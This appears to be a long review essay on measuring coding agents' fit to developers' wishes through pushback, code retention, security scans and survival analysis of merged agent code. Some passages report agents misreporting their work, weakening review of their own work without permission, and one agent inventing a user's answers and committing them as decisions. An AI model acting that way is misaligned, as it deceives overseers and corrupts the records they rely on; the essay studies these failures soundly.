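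A stricter count of objections gives a much lower figure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat and a larger set of public session logs. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a real breakdown, then had it check each episode against the transcript, which removed almost half. They found about five episodes per 100 user messages in command-line tools and 13 per 100 in code editors. These figures are probably too low, because one episode can include several complaints and the method was designed to leave out doubtful cases even if it missed some real ones. Still, the gap between 5% and SWE-chat's 46% suggests that much of the pushback counted in SWE-chat is ordinary steering.

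The episodes that Tang and colleagues kept are better evidence of a mismatch than a rejected completion is, and they show more about its cause. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%. These groups can overlap. The misreadings were often understandable. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate numbered pages. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request.

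In one case of a broken instruction, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration process. This developer had written down the relevant limit, unlike the one whose age check admitted the wrong people, so missing information can't explain the result. The case is therefore closer to misalignment as Chen and colleagues defined it for Codex, but someone would have to run the model again to show that it could have complied. The agent may have lost track of the instruction. The labels for causes are also less reliable than those for the type of problem, and match expert judgement 72% of the time.

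When the transcript showed how a problem was resolved, the agent had fixed it after an objection in 91% of cases and without one in 3%. These figures are weak evidence of how well agents catch their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer had objected to. The data would leave out any bug that an agent noticed and fixed before the developer saw it.

### When the agent writes almost everything

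Users committed 65.0% of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions and 55.9% in collaborative ones. Judged by retention alone, vibe coding would seem to match what users wanted better, but its commits also introduced more possible security flaws. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for commits people wrote themselves.

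Perhaps users kept more code because they checked it less. They pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in the others, but people can object to what a program does without reading its code. Requests about the visible parts of websites and apps had one of the highest rates of pushback, at 74%, probably because anyone can see when a button is in the wrong place. A security flaw usually has no visible effect until someone exploits it. Participants in the experiment by Perry and colleagues missed such flaws too.

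The retention gap may also come partly from how sessions are classified. A session counts as vibe coding only if the user wrote less than 1% of the committed lines, so sessions in which the user repairs much of the agent's code by hand count as collaborative instead. The direct effect is at most about 1.0 point of the 9.1-point gap, because that is the share that comes from fewer overwritten lines. Fewer deletions by the user account for 5.0 points and less rewriting by the agent for 3.1. The total effect could be larger, since people who rewrite a lot of code by hand may also delete more of it.

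The security comparison has weaknesses as well. A third of the findings came from one rule, which flags automated workflows that refer to outside code by a version label. The code's owner could later attach that label to different code. This is a real risk, but a project that sets up several workflows can collect many such findings at once. If people use vibe coding more often to start new projects, some of the difference would reflect the type of work.

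Commit size may also affect these rates. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all added lines, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of them, although vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. The other commits would then contain far more lines, and very large commits often include generated or copied files, which could lower the number of findings per line in those commits.

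Even so, the findings make it unsafe to treat 65.0% as a sign of better output. Most developers presumably want secure code, and these flaws got past them. But 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines is about one in every 2,100 lines, which is very little evidence about whether the rest of the code did what users asked. Vibe coding may well have matched what users wanted better in visible features but worse in security. Researchers could test this by giving the same vibe-coded changes to reviewers who have time to read them and measuring how much more they remove.

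### Failures that users never object to

Pushback and retention each catch some failures that the other misses. If a developer fixes a line in the editor without complaining, the commit shows the change but the conversation doesn't. If the developer complains and the agent makes the repair, the conversation records the problem, but the session survival rate can still be perfect. Neither measure detects a failure that the user doesn't notice.

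In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for such cases in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One common type was the "silent mismatch", in which the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody points it out. In another, the "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer because the assistant sounds certain.

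The 79% figure is probably too high for coding agents. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Of the ten most common subjects, software development was also the most strongly associated with visible failures, presumably because programmers can run the code and see that it fails.

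Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this result is much weaker because the models gave single answers to old prompts and no user saw those answers.

Coding agents can make failures harder to notice by misreporting what they have done. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organization Transluce (2026) used language models to search 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and its own work, for agents that made their results sound more complete or better tested than they were. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. Agents seriously weakened the review of their own work without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and some sessions may be in both groups. Transluce designed the search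 to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and omissions were hard to detect, so milder exaggeration is probably more common.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests a possible reason, which it calls "apparent-success-seeking". On this view, models have learned habits that make their work appear successful, sometimes at the expense of other goals, without any plan to sabotage it. Such an agent would not be intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, but it could still do well on retention. A developer who reads that all the tests pass is more likely to commit the code, so a false report can raise the retention rate, which is supposed to show whether the work was good.

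In one of Transluce's examples, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project and save the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. The agent invented an answer each time, recorded about a dozen product decisions as the user's own and committed the file. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember being asked anything. If they had missed it, the file would have counted as retained, and later agents would have followed the invented answers.

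## How long merged AI code survives

A developer who commits an agent's code may have looked at it for only a few minutes. Once a project merges the code, other people have to work with it, and the project's history records every change they make. If the code was not what anyone wanted, they would presumably soon start rewriting it.

### The claim that AI code is disposable

Early evidence of this came from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. They measured churn, the percentage of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. Churn was 3.3% in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023, and they projected 7.1% for 2024.

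They also reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but they did not measure how much these developers used Copilot and instead assumed 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. The correlation therefore comes from a few yearly values, and anything else that grew mainly in 2023 would correlate with churn about as strongly.

A more basic problem is that the data don't show which lines AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote 30% of new lines in 2023. The overall figure of 5.5% fits all of these cases:

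| Churn of AI lines | Churn of human lines | Overall churn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

AI code is much less stable than human code in the top row and much more stable in the bottom one. The bottom result could happen if companies were rushing their developers that year and AI mostly wrote simple code that nobody needed to change.

GitClear has since obtained records of who uses AI. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), regular AI users churned 9.4 times as many lines per week as non-users. They also produced about 4.2 times as much work, so their churn was about 2.2 times as high relative to output. These figures compare developers rather than AI-written and human-written lines. Harding suggests that heavy users are more likely to be senior, to work at start-ups or to be having an unusually productive week. Regular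 users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier, so most of the fourfold gap in output probably reflects who they are. A newer GitClear study covers 623 million changes up to 2026, and Harding told the trade publication LeadDev that churn had increased "only somewhat" (*Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era*, 2026).

### Lines that are still there when the data end

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests the "disposable code hypothesis", the idea that projects merge agent code quickly but soon modify or delete it. To test this properly, researchers have to label code by author and follow each line. The study did this and used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event.

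In their survival analysis, Rahman and colleagues start a line's lifetime when a project merges the line into its main version. The event that ends the lifetime is the first later commit that deletes the line or changes even one character of it. Many lines were still unchanged when the data ended on December 31, 2025. These lines are censored, which means they lasted at least until that date but their full lifetimes are unknown.

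Take six invented lines of code.

| Line | Days observed | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Modified |
| B | 30 | Modified |
| C | 40 | Unmodified when the data ended |
| D | 60 | Modified |
| E | 120 | Modified |
| F | 150 | Unmodified when the data ended |

The share of lines that last more than 90 days is hard to calculate because the project merged line C only 40 days before the data ended. Counting C as a survivor gives three lines out of six, or 50%. Leaving it out gives two out of five, or 40%, but ignores that C survived its first 40 days, which A and B did not.

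The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses those 40 days and assumes nothing about line C after that. For each day on which someone modified a line, it takes the share of lines still under observation that were not modified that day. It then multiplies these shares together.

| Day | Lines still observed | Modified that day | Share that got through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83.3% |
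| 30 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 66.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 44.4% |
| 120 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 22.2% |

Line C is among the lines observed on days 10 and 30. It has dropped out by day 60 but never counts as modified, so the survival estimate for 90 days is 44.4%. On a graph, survival falls in steps on the four days in the table and stays flat in between. The curve ends at day 150 because nothing is known after that. The median lifetime is 60 days, when the curve first drops below 50%.

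This method assumes that censored lines would have survived at the same rate as other lines of the same age. If the project was about to start a major rewrite when the data ended, the estimate for line C would be too optimistic.

Looking only at the lines that someone has modified would be worse. Their average lifetime here is 55 days, although line F has already lasted 150. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how much this can matter in 120 TypeScript projects. Developers had removed only about a quarter of the sampled lines by the end of the data. An analysis of the removed lines alone found one feature significantly related to how long they lasted, while a survival model that used every line found six.

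### Comparing two groups with a hazard ratio

The hazard is the rate at which people modify the lines that have survived so far. A hazard ratio compares this rate between two groups. Suppose developers modify 2% of the remaining human-written lines of a certain age per day. If the hazard ratio for agent code is 0.83, they modify 1.66% of the remaining agent-written lines of that age per day.

If the ratio of 0.83 is constant, the share of agent lines that survives equals the share of human lines that survives, raised to the power of 0.83. For example, when 65.5% of human lines are left, 70.4% of agent lines are left (0.655^0.83 = 0.704). The ratio doesn't mean that agent lines last 17% longer.

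Researchers usually estimate the ratio with a Cox model, which doesn't require them to specify how the hazard changes as lines get older. Each time someone modifies a line, the model calculates the chance that this line would be the one to change, out of all the lines still unmodified at that age. Suppose one agent line and three human lines are left. If authorship made no difference, the agent line would have a 25% chance of being the next to change. With a hazard ratio of 0.83, its chance is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 3), or 21.7%. The estimate is the ratio that makes the observed sequence of modifications most likely.

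Projects differ greatly in how fast they rewrite code, so Rahman and colleagues compare agent lines only with human lines in the same project. Their model for each project is

hazard = baseline × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × log(1 + lines added) + β₃ × log(1 + files changed)).

Each project has its own baseline, which can rise and fall as lines age. "Agent" is 1 for agent code and 0 for human code. The other two terms adjust for the size of the pull request. The hazard ratio is exp(β₁), so a ratio of 0.83 corresponds to a β₁ of about −0.19.

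### Agent and human code in the same projects

The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025. Rahman and colleagues selected established projects with both agent and human pull requests, which left 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. These added 648,959 lines, not counting copied third-party code and generated files. Regenerating a file makes every line in it appear modified, whether or not anyone was unhappy with the code.

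A few huge pull requests contain a large share of the lines, so the result depends on whether each line or each pull request gets equal weight. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. Developers have modified 91% of the lines, but the figure is 1% if every pull request has equal weight. The main analysis weights pull requests equally because the question is about the code that agents and people typically contribute.

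The results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The study counts Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants, because a developer gives them each task and checks the result. Cognition sells Devin as a more autonomous software engineer.

| Code | Modified by the end of 2025 (equal weights) | Hazard ratio, pull requests weighted equally | Hazard ratio, lines weighted equally |
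|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 28.0% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) | 0.91 (0.69–1.20) |
| Supervised assistants | 24.1% | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) | 0.80 (0.60–1.07) |
| Devin | 38.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) | 1.06 (0.65–1.71) |
| Human | 34.5% | 1 | 1 |

In the main analysis, agent code lasted longer than human code. The difference comes from the supervised assistants, especially Copilot (hazard ratio 0.75) and Codex (0.69). Cursor and Claude Code had ratios above 1, but too few pull requests to tell whether their code differed from human code. Devin's code did not differ significantly from human code in how long it lasted. Its hazard ratio was slightly below 1 even though developers modified more of its lines (38.0%) than human lines (34.5%), because the percentages combine all the projects, while the ratio compares code within each project.

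Weighting lines equally removes the statistical significance, mainly by widening the intervals. Devin's largest pull request contains 41.6% of its lines, so this analysis depends heavily on what happened to one contribution. The hazard ratio for all agents is still below 1, but the interval includes a hazard up to 20% higher than for human code. The data are therefore good evidence that agent code isn't generally disposable, but weaker evidence that it lasts longer than human code. In one unfavourable result for Devin, which counted each block of consecutive lines equally, developers modified its blocks slightly sooner than human ones (hazard ratio 1.24, interval 1.00 to 1.53).

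Changes made in the first two weeks are the most direct test of the churn claim. In that time, developers modified 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of human lines. Within projects, the hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 between two weeks and 90 days, and 0.65 after that, so the overall ratio of 0.83 averages quite different periods.

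The gain in days is small so far. Rahman and colleagues calculated the restricted mean survival time, the average number of days a line stays unmodified within a fixed period. Over 150 days, agent lines lasted 2.2 days longer than human lines, and the interval (−3.4 to 7.9) includes zero. Most of the apparent advantage comes later, when fewer lines are still under observation.

That late advantage may be partly due to when the code was merged. The median merge date was June 18, 2025 for the supervised assistants' pull requests and April 9 for human ones. The 120-day mark therefore fell in mid-October for a typical assistant line and early August for a typical human line. If projects changed less code in the autumn, that alone would make the assistants look better. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same project and month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96 (0.74–1.24).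 Few months had both kinds of code, so this estimate is too imprecise to show whether the advantage is real.

Agents also worked on somewhat different files. About 36% of the supervised assistants' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of human lines, and developers generally modify test code later than other code. Adjusting for this and for each file's recent history raised the overall ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. Stratifying by type of task, such as fixes and new features, made little difference to the result for supervised assistants.

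The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 325 agent pull requests, people had made some of the substantive changes in 22% and all of them in another 6%. Some human pull requests probably contain undisclosed AI code. Both errors would tend to make the two groups look more alike. The study also includes only merged code, so it leaves out code that reviewers rejected.

### Why people change a line or leave it alone

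Longer survival could still be a bad sign if agent code has bugs that take longer to find. In that case, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to agent code. Rahman and colleagues used keywords in commit messages to classify the commits that modified each group's lines.

| Purpose of the commit | Agent code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Improvements and new features | 38.3% | 35.4% |
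| Changes to the environment, such as updated dependencies | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Tests and security | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Unclear | 10.6% | 15.9% |

The profiles were similar. Bug fixes were slightly more common for agent code, but the clearest difference was that it had fewer commits with unclear messages. Each commit counts once per group, however many lines it changes, so 35.6% is not the share of agent lines that had bugs.

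Keyword matching can easily misclassify commits. An earlier version wrongly counted many commits as security work because it found "auth" inside "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers later compared keyword rules with commits they had labelled by hand and found only fair agreement. With better classifiers and a correction for their errors, about one in four of these commits fixed a bug, for both agent and human code. Other studies, including *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), have found more corrective work on agent code.

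Even a commit labeled "fix" may not correct a bug. One commit called "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" was the first to modify 128 lines written by Devin, and it only restyled them. Devin had missed a formatting rule, but the commit isn't evidence that the code did the wrong thing. In the same data, 18.8% of changes to the content of lines affected only whitespace.

Later edits that improve an agent's code or add features are even weaker evidence of a mismatch. The code may have been exactly what the developer wanted until the project's needs changed, as when someone rewrites an age check because of a new law.

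Many lines also disappear for reasons that have little to do with the lines themselves. Removing a feature, for example, deletes its good lines along with its bad ones. Gurov followed about two million lines and found that 25.6% were removed when developers deleted a whole file or more than 20 lines of it at once. Another 20.5% changed in small edits, 46.3% had not been changed or deleted when the data ended, and the rest changed in large rewrites or reformatting. Small edits are more likely to involve a decision about a particular line, and they were also easier to predict. When Gurov ranked lines within a project by risk, the ranking ordered 71% of comparable pairs correctly for small edits but only about 55% for removals, where guessing would get 50%.

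A line can also survive because nobody looks at it. An age check that wrongly excludes eighteen-year-olds may last for years on a page that hardly anyone visits, while on a busy sign-up page someone would probably complain within days. Rahman and colleagues predicted which agent-changed files developers would later modify using only each file's size and number of recent changes. Given one file that developers later modified and one that they didn't, this simple model rated the modified file as more likely to change 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that used the code itself. Survival therefore depends a great deal on how active a part of the project is.

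Developers may also be paying less attention to old code. According to LeadDev, GitClear found that changes to code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023. If people are leaving old code alone, both human and AI code will last longer without being any closer to what people wanted. Comparing the two within one project helps, but only if they are in files that are edited equally often.

### Problems that stay in place

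Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by following known problems instead of ordinary lines. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 projects. Each commit bore the marks of one of five AI assistants. They ran static analysis, which looks for problems without running the code, on the files before and after each commit and found 484,366 problems that the commits had introduced. They then checked whether each problem was still in the project's latest version.

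Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 were still there, or 22.7%. The share hardly depended on age.

| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

It looks as though most of these problems disappear within three months and the rest tend to stay. If developers were steadily fixing them all, fewer of the oldest ones should be left. But the groups come from different commits, so they may have started out different. A better test would record when each problem disappeared and plot a Kaplan-Meier curve.

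The 22.7% can't safely be compared with the 72% of agent code that *Will It Survive?* found still unmodified at the end, so the gap doesn't establish that developers find and remove bad code much faster than code in general. Liu and colleagues count a problem as gone if someone deletes the whole file. They also searched every branch of each project, including work that may never have reached the main version, so a problem on an abandoned branch could count as resolved although nobody had fixed it.

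Liu and colleagues also made no comparison with human code, so 22.7% could be better or worse than usual. They left it out because so many developers use AI without leaving a trace. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problem that the tools detected, but those commits averaged 17.5 problems each, so a few bad commits can have a large effect on the total.

Most of these problems are weak evidence that a user didn't get what they wanted. About 89% are "code smells", such as unused variables or overly broad error handling, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily stop it from working. A developer who wanted a quick prototype might not mind them. AI commits also removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 compared with 432,748). But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

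Errors that make a program fail are only 6% of the total, but they are much clearer mismatches with what users want. In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, Devin wrote a function call that used an undefined variable, `cache`. The program would fail whenever it reached that line, and the error remained for 42 days before a maintainer fixed it. A retention check after two weeks or a month would have counted the line as a success. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, made a web request without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the other server never answered. That code was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

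### Whose decision the history records

Whether merged code survives also depends on people who never spoke to the agent. A developer asks for the code, a reviewer decides whether to merge it, and maintainers may change it months later. If the developer asks for an age check and a maintainer later replaces it with a shared function, the edit reflects what the maintainer wanted for the project and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misunderstood the developer.

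A merge usually shows that a person accepted the code. In *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), an agent account approved 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%, and in 33 of those a person had already finished reviewing the code. But the person who accepts the code is often the one who asked for it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of human ones. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no reviews or comments from anyone else.

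When no one else reviews the code, the merge adds little to what the requester's own acceptance already showed. When there is a separate reviewer, the merge shows that the code met the project's standards, which may be stricter than the requester's. A reviewer can reject code for not fitting the project's design even if it does exactly what the requester asked. A reviewer who never sees the original request can also approve tidy code that solves the wrong problem.

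*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that humans made most of the later modifications to agent code. To judge whether the code did what the requester wanted, researchers need to know whether the same person requested and modified it. They could match the account that requested the code with the accounts that later modified it, and treat the requester's early corrections separately from everyone else's changes. They would also need to know what the request was. A developer may ask for a temporary workaround, get exactly that, and delete it ten days later as planned, but GitClear's measure would still count those lines as churn.

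## Why survival studies disagree

Several other studies followed agent code after it was merged, and their conclusions differ from those of *Will It Survive?* and from each other. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) concluded that agent code changes more over time than human code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) found that files created by agents needed less maintenance than human files. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller) found no clear difference overall but more bug fixing in agent code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), the result depended on the agent. Rahman and colleagues also discuss *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), in which agent pull requests needed follow-up fixes more often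 than human ones.

| Study | Data | Unit and window | Comparison with human code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | About 110,000 pull requests | First commit of each pull request; up to 3 weeks | Sample balanced by project popularity | Human commits kept all their lines more often than every agent's |
| Sawada and colleagues | 3,238 commits | File; 6 months | Same projects, pooled | Less maintenance of agent files |
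| Xia and Miller | 182 projects | Line; up to 13 months | Within each project | No significant difference overall; 49% higher rate of corrective changes to agent code |
| Kraishan | 26,283 merged pull requests | Most-changed file in each pull request; 90 days | Partly the same projects, pooled | Less churn for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor; Codex and Devin similar to people |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 218 projects | Pull request; 30 days | Within each project | 62% higher odds of a follow-up fix for agents |

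These studies count different things, and the size of a contribution can push their results in opposite directions. Kraishan divides the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file by the number of lines the pull request changed. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the human median was 52. At those sizes, 2.5 later commits to the Claude Code file and 2.8 to the human one would give those rates. Before dividing by size, Kraishan found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people.

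Popescu and colleagues mainly compare how often commits keep all the lines they added. If each line has a 1% chance of changing, a 10-line commit stays intact 90% of the time and a 100-line commit 37%. This measure therefore penalizes large contributions, whereas Kraishan's rewards them.

A revert means someone has undone a change, but revert rates can be hard to interpret. Kraishan reports that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the most-changed file, so some of them may have undone a different change to that file. About 71% of the agent pull requests also came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. Codex may have had fewer reverts partly because people used it in different projects.

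Even a single study can give different answers depending on how it compares the code. At the end of Xia and Miller's data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unmodified, but the hazard ratio of 1.11 suggests that agent lines were modified at a slightly higher rate. As with Devin's code in *Will It Survive?*, the percentages combine all the projects, while the ratio compares code within each one. The agent lines were also newer on average, so they had less time to change.

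### The same lines, measured 88 ways

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. For *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, they went back to the 854,139 lines in their earlier study, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects. They varied nine choices:

- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to keep
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
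- what counts as a modification
- how to work out the purpose of a modification
- whether to compare code across projects or only within them
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who modified it.

They combined several of these choices in a specification curve. The curve shows the estimate from every reasonable specification, or complete set of analysis choices, sorted from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each estimate marked underneath. This makes it easy to see if, for example, all the high estimates come from one way of counting.

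The curve has 88 specifications, 44 for supervised assistants (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) and 44 for Devin. In each group, 22 compare code across all the projects and 22 compare it only within the same project. The 88 results are not independent because they reuse the same lines, so Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels that identify agent and human pull requests 500 times, recalculating the curve each time, to see how many significant results would appear by chance.

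For supervised assistants, the choice of specification rarely reversed the result. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of the 44 specifications, and there was no significant difference in 19. It was modified sooner in only one, which counted blocks of consecutive lines and followed them by line number, a method that produces many false modifications. Shuffling the labels rarely produced as many results in favour of the assistants.

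Most of this advantage comes from Copilot. Within projects, its hazard ratio was 0.65, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.95, while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. The curve also leaves some alternative explanations open, because none of its specifications compares only code merged in the same month. When Rahman and colleagues made that comparison in their first study, the supervised assistants' advantage nearly disappeared, though that estimate was imprecise.

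Devin's results depend much more on the method. The estimates below compare its code with human code across all projects.

| How the analysis counts the code | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Every pull request equally | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Every block of lines equally | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Every line equally, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |

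The largest pull request added 36,537 lines to the pdfme project, and only 4.8% of them changed. Leaving out this pull request moves the estimate from slightly better than human code to noticeably worse, although neither estimate is statistically significant.

### Thousands of lines, but only a few projects

The intervals in that table are wide because lines in the same project tend to change together. Suppose a study follows ten projects with 1,000 agent lines each. In three of them, a single commit rewrites all the agent lines, and in the other seven, no agent lines change. Overall, 30% of the 10,000 lines have changed. If each line were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. But the lines within each project all had the same outcome, so the study has only ten independent observations and the margin is about 28 points.

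Standard errors clustered by repository allow for this. The analysis still uses every line, but it estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary between repositories. When every line counts equally, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if the lines are treated as independent. Clustering widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, which includes both much longer and much shorter survival than human code.

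When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications comparing Devin's code with human code across projects showed Devin's code being modified sooner. With clustered errors, only three did. Shuffling the labels produced at least three such results about a third of the time, so those three are weak evidence of a real difference.

Within projects, none of the 22 specifications showed a significant difference between Devin's code and human code, but this doesn't establish that Devin's code lasts as long. Only 31 projects contained both, so the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than about a third of the human rate or more than about three times it. Collecting more recent data from the same projects would hardly help, because in the first half of 2026 Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 projects, and 724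 of its 780 pull requests were in one project.

Individual projects can give opposite results. In wandb/weave, 17.2% of the supervised assistants' lines changed, compared with 93.2% of human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, but assistants wrote only 30 lines of that project. Xia and Miller found that agent code did worse relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review, but the six project characteristics they examined explained only about 6% of the variation between projects.

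### Other designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of the five other studies to their own data, as closely as they could. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unmodified, compared with 88.6% of Devin's and 81.8% of Claude Code's. This agrees with Popescu and colleagues, but the shares for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%) were higher than for people. When Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same project, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer.

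Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference between agent and human code within projects. The result for bug fixes and other corrections depended on how they classified commits. The hazard ratio for corrective changes to agent code was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, but neither was significant.

This doesn't refute Xia and Miller's hazard ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Their classifier, which used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, agreed closely with hand labels on 100 commits, unlike the keyword rules in the reanalysis. Xia and Miller also had more recent data. Their result is reasonable evidence that agent code needed more correction in the projects they studied, though the difference is small in absolute terms. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent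 lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of about 13 lines per 1,000.

The studies also disagree about who does the later work. In the reanalysis, people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. Sawada and colleagues similarly found that people did 83% of the maintenance on agent files. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reported that the same agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes.

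Part of this gap may come from differences in what the studies count. In the reanalysis, all 71 follow-up pull requests that agents made to Devin's code within 30 days came from Devin itself, but these were only about a quarter of all follow-up pull requests to that code. Verified fixes are also a narrower category than later changes in general, and agents may make a larger share of those fixes.

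Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, a larger share than in the reanalysis. This may be because they chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them for five months longer, until May 2026. People may now be making a smaller share of these changes themselves, in which case the 87.7% would already be out of date. Counting lines instead of commits doesn't explain the difference, because agents' share in the reanalysis was even lower by line.

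An agent that modifies its own code may be continuing the original work rather than fixing a mistake. Devin typically modified its code within three days, and Rahman and colleagues found that the change was part of the original work in 14 of the 20 cases they examined. Seven of those 14 were the next item in a series of similar pull requests. A developer who splits a job into steps can produce edits like these even if every step was what they wanted.

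### How a rename can look like a rejection

Suppose an agent writes a 40-line file, `checks.py`, which includes the line `if user.age > 18:`. Ten days after the merge, a developer renames the file to `access.py` and the variable `user`, which appears in six lines, to `member`. Ten days later, the developer corrects `>` to `>=`. The rest of the agent's code is unchanged, but the retention rate a study reports will depend on how it tracks lines through these edits.

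| Rule | Lines counted as modified | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Look for each line in the old file | 40 | 0% |
| Follow the renamed file and count any change to the text | 6 | 85% |
| Follow the renamed file and ignore new names | 1 | 97.5% |
| Follow the renamed file and count only deleted lines | 0 | 100% |

Under the first rule, the developer appears to have rejected everything, because the old file no longer exists. The second rule counts the age check as modified, but it would record the new variable name on day 10 and miss the correction on day 20, because survival analysis usually stops following a line at its first change. Only the third rule identifies the line that the developer corrected.

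Rahman and colleagues tested a definition similar to the third rule. Their definition counts a change only if it alters the structure of the surrounding code, and ignores new names, values and formatting. Of the changes they could classify, the definition ignored 14.2% for Devin's code and 5.8% for human code. But a changed value can matter. If the developer had fixed the age check by writing `> 17`, this definition would have ignored the fix.

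Errors in tracking lines of code can change a study's results. On the same sample, tracking by line number gave a modification rate of 64.5% for human code, while Rahman and colleagues got 29.0% by following each line through renames and moves. After checking about 300 lines by hand, they estimated that only 36% of the modifications found by line number were real, compared with 99% for the other method. The false modifications affected human code more than Devin's, which lowered Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99 and made its code look better.

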